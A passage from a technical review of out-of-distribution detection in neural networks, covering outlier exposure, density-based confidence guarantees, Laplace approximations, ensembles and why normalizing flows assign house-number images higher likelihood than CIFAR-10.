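The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. The method also worked on text. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative had an AUROC of 0.616 at detecting other kinds of writing, and training it to be unsure on sentences from Wikipedia raised this to 0.893.

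These averages combine very different results across test sets. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.879 to 0.933, an improvement that training on noise had not produced. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, it rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks and cars in CIFAR-10. The Places365 classifier also improved little on 69 types of scene missing from its training set, from 0.615 to 0.631.

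### The choice of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the auxiliary data. When they used training images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other new images no better than before. Images from a generator trained alongside the classifier raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and real images raised it to 0.972.

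The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. With 50,000 of the 80 million images, detection was almost as good as with the larger samples used in the main experiments. But a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in only ten classes. The outliers didn't have to resemble the test images. The SVHN classifier, trained with natural photographs as outliers, became better at detecting emojis. For text, however, Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the outliers more like the training data, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues.

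In later work, exposure to outliers helped with some unseen kinds of input but not others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from another set of natural images. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits differ so much from natural images. They argue that the features separating the training data from one kind of outlier often fail to separate it from another.

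A smaller experiment used a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra "other" class, whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Those animals are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

Li and colleagues also found that exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes with a changed appearance, a drop that the earlier tests had missed. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell as well, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible change. A network trained to be unsure about a wide range of images can become unsure about an unusual picture of a cat, which it should still recognise.

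*RODEO* (2025) compares several sources of outliers on the same datasets. The table shows detection scores out of 100.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CT scans of the head | MRI scans of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 45.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 90.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Outliers adapted to each dataset | 87.4 | 99.4 | 87.3 | 76.3 |

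ImageNet photographs worked as well as adapted outliers for CIFAR-10, which also consists of photographs, and slightly better for a set of industrial images (64.6 against 61.5). They worked much worse than adapted outliers for head scans.

Outlier exposure can also help a network detect kinds of object that weren't among the training outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained on street scenes with artificial objects painted in. The objects came from 90 classes, 20 of which also occurred in the test scenes. The detector could also find objects outside its list of outlier classes. Performance fell when the list was shorter, which the paper attributes to reduced variety rather than the loss of the overlapping classes. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), notes that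 methods in its field use different outliers and that little research examines how the choice affects results.

Training on many varied outliers from the same source as the familiar data still leaves a large error. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Averaged over several test datasets, ordinary outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.858 and a false positive rate of 69% at a 95% true positive rate. The paper's own method lowered the false positive rate to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808.

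*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the equal probabilities used as the target in outlier exposure. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the penalty trains the network to give both classes the same probability. *AOE* replaces the equal probabilities with a softened version of the network's own prediction, which keeps the truck somewhat ahead of the cat. The paper's theory compares upper limits on how well the scores can separate familiar and new images. A method with a lower upper limit doesn't necessarily separate them worse, so the experiments are stronger evidence. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the method reduced the false positive rate by 9.11 percentage points on clearly different images but by only 0.64 points on similar ones.

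### A guarantee from density models

Neither noise nor real outliers guarantee low confidence on inputs that training didn't include. Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee by adding two density models to the classifier, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers. Their classifier mixes a neural network's output with a uniform guess, as the later one of Meinke and colleagues does. The weight q(x) on the network's output comes from the two densities p(x | in) and p(x | out) instead of a second network:

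q(x) = p(x | in) / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)].

In this formula, λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Mixing in equal probabilities for all classes lowers the confidence but never changes which class is most probable.

Each density is an average of 100 Gaussian bell curves. Meinke and Hein fitted the curves together with the classifier, taking outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and kept every outlier curve at least twice as wide as the widest curve for familiar inputs. Far from all the centres both densities approach zero, but the narrower curves fall much faster. The ratio p(x | in) / p(x | out) therefore also tends to zero, and so does q(x). Whatever the neural network's output, every class probability satisfies

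p(k | x) ≤ (1/K) [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) p(x | in) / p(x | out)].

For any ε > 0, there is thus a distance from the training data beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K.

The one-dimensional classifier with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x) shows the effect. Suppose the familiar inputs and the outliers both follow normal distributions centred at zero, with standard deviations 1 and 2, and λ is 1. The ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density is then 2 exp(−0.375x²). Training on the outliers lowers the confidence from 0.73 to 0.63 at x = 1, and from 0.95 to 0.53 at x = 3. Beyond about x = 3.8 the confidence can't exceed 0.505, while the original classifier's keeps rising towards 1.

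A second guarantee limits confidence throughout a ball around any chosen point. Meinke and Hein derive it by bounding the familiar density from above and the outlier density from below within the ball. They found the largest ball around each of 200 uniform noise images per dataset in which confidence stays below 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other methods.

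Outlier exposure failed this test around every noise image on all five datasets. The search found points where the classifier's confidence was higher than its median confidence on familiar test images. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 on ordinary uniform noise and 0.000 on the points found by the search. ACET, here trained around real photographs, passed for every noise image on three datasets and failed for 3% to 3.5% of them on the other two. The comparison favours the new method, because its guarantee determined which regions were searched.

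The density models made the classifier somewhat worse on familiar images. Test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The classifier also gave about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, the limit that Meinke and Hein had set for noise.

The guarantee is weak for inputs that the density models can't separate from the training data. With ten classes and λ = 1, it allows confidence up to 0.55 where the two densities are equal, and up to 0.92 where the familiar density is ten times higher. Photographs of new objects can be among these inputs, because the bell curves compare pixel values, not content. In the tests, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.942 with the density models, 0.953 with outlier exposure and 0.873 with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, the figures were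 0.802, 0.816 and 0.786.

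## Replacing fixed weights with a distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training examples about as well. Networks with these other weights make similar predictions near the examples but can differ widely far from them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, attributed overconfidence far from the data mainly to ignoring this uncertainty about the weights. They proposed keeping a probability distribution over the weights and averaging the predictions of all the networks it describes.

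### Averaging over the weights

With two classes, the gap f(x) between the two logits can serve as a single logit. The first class has probability σ(f(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A distribution over the weights turns f(x) into a random quantity. If it is normal with mean m(x) and variance v(x), averaging σ(f(x)) over it gives approximately

p(first class | x) ≈ σ(m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))).

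Averaging therefore divides the mean logit by a term that equals 1 when the weights are known exactly and grows with the variance. The factor π/8, about 0.39, comes from replacing σ with a cumulative normal curve of similar shape, for which the average has an exact formula.

Suppose only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Let φ(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features. The logit then has mean m(x) = μ · φ(x) and variance v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). Far along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the scaling factor α, so the logit's mean grows like α and its variance like α². The divisor contains the square root of the variance, so it also grows like α. The ratio of the mean to the divisor therefore approaches a finite value, and the confidence stays below 1.

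The earlier layers can keep their fixed weights. Their outputs multiply the uncertain weights of the last layer, which is enough to make the variance grow with the input. For any input, the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)),

where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers, using an approximation in which the output depends linearly on the weights.

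The proof doesn't require the Gaussian to come from Bayes' theorem. When Kristiadi and colleagues used a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, confidence far from the training data also stayed below 1, but predictions near the data no longer followed its structure.

### The Laplace approximation

Bayes' theorem defines a distribution over the weights, the posterior, which combines a prior distribution with the fit to the training data. For a neural network it is too complicated to compute exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian in three steps:

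1. Train the network as usual. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the result is a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred at zero.
2. Measure the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from them. The matrix of these curvatures is the Hessian, H.
3. Centre a Gaussian on the trained weights with covariance Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹, where σ₀² is the variance of the prior and I is the identity matrix.

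A weight has low variance if small changes to it make the fit much worse, and high variance if the data hardly constrain it. The method can be added to an existing network without retraining. Applying it to the last layer alone takes little computation. For a two-class version of ResNet-152, a large image classifier with 2,048 features, this means inverting one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix once.

With two classes, the method doesn't move the decision boundary. The divisor is always positive, so the averaged logit has the same sign as the original, and the probability is 0.5 at the same inputs. Accuracy therefore doesn't change. With more classes, the corresponding formula gives each logit its own divisor, so the predicted class can change if its logit is very uncertain.

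### How low the confidence gets

The table shows the size of the effect for a classifier with one feature and a mean weight of 3. It compares the confidence at a feature value of 1, which could be typical of the training data, with its limit as the feature value grows.

| Variance of the weight | Confidence at feature value 1 | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weight) | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.992 |
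| 4 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

In the last three rows, confidence far from the training data has an upper limit below 1. It is low only when the variance is large, and a large variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Confidence still rises with the feature in every row. Similarly, in any ReLU network without bias terms, scaling up an input never makes this classifier less confident.

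Very far from the training data, each possible weight gives a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1, depending on its sign, so the average approaches the share of weights that are positive. With a variance of 4, that share is 0.93, close to the 0.92 from the approximate formula. Averaging lowers confidence to the extent that plausible networks disagree about the class.

The bound can also be too weak to be useful. With 100 features, each with a mean weight of 3 and a variance of 1, ‖μ‖ is 30 and the bound is within about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of 1.

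Widening the prior doesn't always help. Suppose the single feature equals 1 on 100 training examples. The curvature is then about 100 × 0.953 × 0.047, or 4.5, so the variance of the weight can't exceed 1/4.5, or 0.22, under any prior. The limiting confidence is above 0.9999. A feature that is zero on every training example adds nothing to the curvature. Its weight keeps the full variance of the prior, and weight decay pulls its mean to zero. The Laplace approximation can therefore produce low confidence on inputs that activate features that were zero throughout training, but much less so on inputs that only enlarge features that were already active.

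Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance after training. Tuning it only on validation images similar to the training data would ignore how the network behaves far from that data, so they also favoured values that gave low confidence on uniform noise images. Like ACET, the method uses artificial outliers, but only to set this variance.

Another common rule is to choose the prior variance that makes the training data most probable. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that this rule can give different uncertainties to networks that compute the same function. In a network of the form c · max(0, ax), tripling a and dividing c by three leaves every output unchanged. But if a and c both start at 1 and the squared inputs add up to the variance of the noise in the data, this rescaling raises the selected prior variance from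 2.4 to 9.2. Pal and Rai avoid this by first rescaling each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed balance.

### Tests on scaled noise and new images

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested classifiers of two easily confused classes on 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied by 100. Across four datasets, average confidence on the noise was between 98.8% and 100% with fixed weights, and between 50.6% and 67.5% with a Laplace approximation of the last layer. The AUROC for distinguishing noise from familiar images rose from at most 0.51 to at least 0.94. Average confidence on familiar images also fell, from 94–100% to 66–81%.

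The theorem covers only two classes, so the tests with more classes were an open question. Here the noise was multiplied by 2,000.

| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence, fixed weights | Confidence, Laplace | AUROC, fixed weights | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5% | 45.9% | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |
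| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 74.6% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 53.5% | 42.7% | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 99.5% | 5.9% | 0.028 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | – | – |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 66.3% | 56.0% | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The method almost completely solved the problem of scaled noise for the CIFAR classifiers but had little effect on it for MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the last layer's weight variances may have been too small on MNIST, perhaps because of the architecture and training. One version, which put a Gaussian over the weights of all the layers, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. However, it took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the original network.

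On real images from other datasets, confidence fell considerably but the AUROC improved by less than 0.02, so most of the reduction did little to separate new images from familiar ones. It did lower the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 13.1% to 3.6%, because the original network was overconfident on familiar images as well. On MNIST the error stayed at about 7%.

### Variance that grows faster

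In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed the confidence that remains far from the training data. If the variance grows only like α², the limiting confidence for two classes stays above one half whenever the mean favours a class. Faster growth would bring it down to one half.

They obtained such a variance by adding a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. It corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units with random weights, spaced evenly along each input axis so that each switches on at a different point c. At a distance x from the origin, the units with c below x are on, and each contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². Adding up (x − c)² over all c from 0 to x gives x³/3. Beyond some distance,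 a finite network has no more units to switch on, so its variance grows only like x².

The added process has a mean of zero and does not bias the prediction toward any class. With it, the mean logit grows like α and the standard deviation grows like α^1.5. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore shrinks like 1/√α, and the confidence tends to 1/K for K classes. Unlike the earlier theorem, this result covers any number of classes. It relies on the same kind of approximate formula for the averaged probabilities.

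Confidence can decline slowly. In the one-feature example with mean weight 3 and variance 1, adding a variance of 0.01x³ gives a confidence of 0.93 at x = 1, which rises to 0.989 at x = 10 before falling to 0.81 at x = 1,000 and 0.54 at x = 100,000. With a larger coefficient, confidence declines closer to the data. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, confidence on scaled images fell to the uniform level at fairly small scaling factors, including on MNIST.

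The extra variance is close to zero near the origin, and centring and scaling the inputs places the training data there. The process can therefore be added to a trained network without changing its mean prediction. For the same reason, it has little effect on new images with pixel values in the usual range. So Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the process to the outputs of the hidden layers, where a new image may lie far from the training images even if its pixel values don't. They tuned its strength with blurred noise images. The table gives the average false positive rate at 95% over five OOD datasets.

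| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Last-layer Laplace with added process | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The improvement on MNIST is large, but the CIFAR-100 classifier still accepted nearly two thirds of the new images. Tuning with noise also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned with real photographs instead, detection improved further but calibration got even worse. New images often lie close to familiar ones, so a single strength setting for each layer can't give high variance to the new images and low variance to the familiar ones.

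### Deep ensembles

A Laplace approximation describes the weights around only one trained solution. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the last-layer method's omission of uncertainty in the features. A deep ensemble covers several solutions. It averages the predicted probabilities of networks that share an architecture but were trained separately from different random starting weights.

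Each member is an ordinary ReLU network, so its confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. If all five members of an ensemble choose the same class, the confidence of their averaged prediction also tends to 1, while a three-to-two split gives 0.6. Measures of disagreement have the same weakness, because members that all choose the same class show no disagreement however far away the input is. The method therefore works only if the members disagree on new inputs, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. In experiments by Ulmer and Cinà on a two-dimensional dataset, an ordinary ensemble had large regions of constant uncertainty far from the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage differences between members.

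Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to every member of an ensemble. Each member's confidence then stays below 1 far from the training data, so the average does too, even when all the members agree. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers was 0.917 for a single network, 0.936 for last-layer Laplace, 0.954 for an ensemble and 0.962 for the combination. The ensemble separated the two datasets better than last-layer Laplace, although its average confidence on house numbers was slightly higher, at 62.8% against 60.5%.

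Ensembles don't improve detection on every dataset. In tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, an ensemble had a lower false positive rate than a single network on SVHN (11.3% against 17.8%) but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (51.0% against 38.9%).

### Features that preserve distance

Ulmer and Cinà mention distance-aware networks as another possible remedy. One of these, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process whose uncertainty depends on how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. This requires distant inputs to have distant features, but an ordinary network can map very different inputs to nearly the same features.

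SNGP therefore limits the weights of residual layers, which output x + g(x). If g's outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs, and L is below 1, the layer's outputs are at least 1 − L times as far apart as its inputs. This guarantee weakens with depth. With L = 0.9, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only a ten-billionth of the original distance, although they may preserve much more in practice. Even a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly could miss a new kind of object if its pictures lie close to pictures of familiar objects.

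### Evidence that vanishes far away

A natural posterior network combines its own estimate with a default prediction. The weight on its own estimate, called the evidence, depends on how densely the training examples cover the region around the input's features. A normalizing flow estimates this density. The combined prediction is

(n₀ × default + n × network's estimate) / (n₀ + n),

where n is the evidence and n₀ is a fixed weight for the default. Suppose n₀ is 1, the default gives two classes equal probability, and the network gives one of them 0.99. The combined probability is 0.985 if the evidence is 99, but only 0.505 if it is 0.01.

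A theorem guarantees that the evidence tends to zero as almost any input is scaled up, under two conditions. First, in every linear region, the matrix that maps inputs to features must have linearly independent rows, which makes the features of almost any scaled input grow without bound. Second, the estimated density must have bounded derivatives, so that it can't continue to have narrow peaks at ever greater distances. If the features stopped changing in some outer region, the first condition would fail and the evidence there could stay high.

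*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapts this design to predict how gene activity in single cells changes after an experimenter alters one or two genes. For genes unlike those in training, the prediction reverts to the gene activity of untreated cells. Confidence fell, as it should, when the number of unseen genes in a pair rose from zero to two. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy, while discarding 10% at random made no significant difference.

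The confidence scores were still poorly calibrated, with errors between 0.31 and 0.50 on three datasets, slightly lower than those of the comparison methods. The theorem is of little use here because the network represents each gene by a fixed list of numbers, which is not scaled up. The network's behaviour on unseen genes depends on whether the estimated density is low at their features. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this density is only an indirect measure of the model's uncertainty.

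## An image model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers

Bishop's rule of rejecting low-density inputs requires a good density model of the training data but no classifier. By 2018 such models existed for small colour photographs. That October, Nalisnick and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and found that it gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. Choi, Jang and Alemi independently reported the same reversal in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). When they used likelihood to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN, the AUROC was 0.075, meaning that the house number had the higher likelihood in more than nine out of ten pairs of one image from each dataset.

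### The change-of-variables formula

Most of the experiments used normalizing flows, because their likelihoods are exact. If a flow f turns an input x into a noise vector f(x) of the same length, and the noise has density p_z, normally a standard Gaussian, the log-likelihood of x is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

Here ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volumes near x, and the logarithm of that factor is the volume term. For example, if x is a single number, f(x) = 2x, and 2x is standard normal, then x has a standard deviation of one half. Its bell curve is half as wide and must be twice as high, so the density at zero is 2 × 0.399, about 0.80.

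The determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix takes too long to compute for every training image. Flows for images therefore use coupling layers, which make it easy. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x_a and x_b. It leaves x_a unchanged and replaces x_b with

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a)).

A neural network uses x_a to compute the shift t and the log-scale s for each value in x_b. The layer is invertible because it leaves x_a unchanged, so the same network can recompute t and s from the output and undo the change. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values of s. A flow stacks many such layers and changes the split from layer to layer. Glow, the flow in these experiments, also mixes the colour channels between coupling layers by multiplying them by a small matrix.

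### Likelihoods on other datasets

The table gives the results of Nalisnick and colleagues in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey images | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random images | 15.773 |
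| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain black images | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random images | 8.686 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. This likelihood was within 0.33 bits per dimension of the one given by a model trained on house numbers (SVHN). Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. Random images scored far worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform model, so a likelihood threshold can reject pure noise.

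The reversal also occurred in a Glow trained on CelebA faces and tested on the SVHN house numbers. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet itself, by a large margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. RealNVP, an older flow, behaved the same way. So did a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and a variational autoencoder when Nalisnick and colleagues tested them on SVHN and on MNIST digits. The cause therefore can't be peculiar to flows.

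Swapping the two datasets removes the problem. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gives images of clothes a lower likelihood than handwritten digits. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained their own Glow models and measured how well likelihood separates the datasets.

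| Trained on | New images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.133 |
| FashionMNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.802 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.055 means the two sets of likelihoods hardly overlap. A detector could catch the house numbers by also rejecting images with unusually high likelihoods, which is the idea behind typicality tests. This would do little to detect celebrities' faces, because the CIFAR-10 model assigns them about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images.

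### Outliers, early stopping, the volume term and averaging

Nalisnick and colleagues checked several possible causes. Histograms showed that the likelihoods were higher for house numbers as a whole, so a few extreme images had not distorted the averages. House numbers also had the higher likelihood throughout training, so training for too long was not the cause.

They then looked at the two terms of the formula separately. The noise term log p_z was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a similar imbalance within CIFAR-10. When they ranked its test images by likelihood under Glow, the ranking correlated at 0.9975 with a ranking by the volume term and at 0.588 with a ranking by the noise term.

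To test whether the volume term was the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow whose coupling layers shift values but don't scale them. The channel mixing in this model changes volumes by the same factor for every image, so the volume term is the same for all of them. The model still assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different random starting weights and averaged the densities they gave each image, but the gap barely changed. The average of five densities is at least a fifth of the largest, so its logarithm is at most 2.3 bits below that of the largest. If all five models give house numbers log-densities thousands of bits higher than CIFAR-10 images, their average must do so too.

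Choi and colleagues also trained five Glow models but combined them differently. Their score is the mean of the five log-likelihoods minus their variance, which penalises images on which the models disagree. It raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.075 to 1.000. With variational autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits rose only from 0.423 to 0.766. The variance can dominate the score because log-likelihoods of images are large numbers. A gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,300 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and a standard deviation of 48 nats between the models gives a variance of about 2,300, enough to cancel it. Choi and colleagues found the success on house numbers puzzling. They had expected the score to miss them because, in a toy example with Gaussians, it was highest at the centre, as the likelihood was.

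### Data of smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that house numbers have a higher likelihood because their pixel values vary less. The effect is easiest to see with a single value x and a standard Gaussian as the model. The log-density is −½ log(2π) − x²/2, and its average over data with mean zero and variance v is

−½ log(2π) − v/2.

Data drawn from the model have v = 1. Data with half the variance score 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) higher per dimension because they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, this adds up to about 1,100 bits. Data with no variance, all at the mean, score 0.72 bits higher per dimension. The effect isn't symmetric, since the wider data score 0.5 nats lower per dimension if the Gaussian is fitted to the narrower data instead.

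For other densities, Nalisnick and colleagues used a second-order Taylor expansion of log p around a point x₀. Let Σ_p be the covariance matrix of the training data and Σ_q that of the new data, and suppose that both have the mean x₀. The constant term of the expansion is the same for both datasets, and the first-order term averages to zero. What remains is

average of log p over new data − average over training data ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)],

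where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀ and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the one-dimensional example H is −1 and the variances differ by −0.5, which gives 0.25 nats again. In general, if the log-density curves downwards around the mean in every direction and the new data vary less in every direction, their average likelihood is higher.

In a constant-volume flow, the volume term has no curvature, so H depends only on the noise density and the map f. Nalisnick and colleagues simplified the expression to one variance difference for each of the three colour channels. For house numbers compared with CIFAR-10 images, it is

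(1/2σ²) [α₁² (61.9 − 49.6) + α₂² (59.2 − 52.7) + α₃² (68.1 − 53.6)]
= (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²].

In each bracket, the larger number is the variance of a CIFAR-10 channel and the smaller one is the variance of the corresponding SVHN channel. Both are summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values between 0 and 1. σ² is the variance of the noise, and the α's come from the weights that mix the channels. Squares can't be negative, so for any weights that don't make all three α's zero, the result is positive and house numbers should have the higher likelihood.

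This would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging closed the gap. It also fits the ImageNet results, because ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets and SVHN the smallest. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the explanation further by moving pixel values towards the middle of their range, which makes images greyer and reduces their variance. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

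The derivation relies on strong approximations. A second-order expansion is accurate only near x₀, but CIFAR-10 images lie about 14 units from their mean on average, on a scale where the maximum distance between two images is 55. The two datasets' means differ by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels, depending on the position. The calculation also ignores covariance between pixels and computes the flow's derivatives from the channel mixing alone, as if the shifts in the coupling layers didn't depend on the image. Taken literally, this last assumption makes the flow an affine map and its density a Gaussian. The claim that the sign is the same for all weights depends on these simplifications. It also covers only constant-volume flows, which excludes ordinary Glow models.

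### Objections to the variance account

Just and Ghosal (2019) objected in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* that the mean and variance of each pixel leave out how the pixels vary together. For example, a ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and can have a smaller variance in every direction, but the two don't overlap.

Correlation between pixels can reverse the result. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the training data each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so their difference has variance 0.02. In the new data, the pixels each have variance 0.5 and vary independently. Each pixel varies less, but their difference has variance 1, fifty times as large as in training. A Gaussian fitted to the training data gives the new data an average log-likelihood 24 nats lower than it gives the training data.

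Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly (AUROC 1.0). This Gaussian is a simple constant-volume flow, because the map that turns it into standard noise is affine and stretches space equally everywhere. The result therefore counts against the variance account even for constant-volume flows, since similar means and smaller variances per pixel were not enough to give SVHN the higher likelihood.

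Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation on Glow by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The average pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the noisy house numbers now had a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the measured change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two brightness levels. Their Glow model had a varying volume term, so the experiment tests variance as a general explanation, not the derivation for constant-volume flows.

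An exact formula gives a different account of the reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, pointed out that the average log-likelihood of data from a distribution Q is

−KL(Q ‖ model) − entropy(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the model describes Q and is never negative. The entropy measures how spread out Q is. In the Gaussian example, halving the variance lowers the entropy by 0.347 nats and raises the divergence by 0.097 nats, and the difference is the gain of 0.25 nats. House numbers are simpler than the scenes in CIFAR-10 and probably have much lower entropy, so they can score higher even though the model fits them worse.

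The entropy alone can't produce the reversal, because a large enough divergence would outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that if the two kinds of image don't overlap at all, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would have an infinite divergence from SVHN. The measured likelihoods are finite and high, which suggests that the model's fit is part of the problem. This doesn't explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles assigns such high likelihoods to house numbers.

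### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

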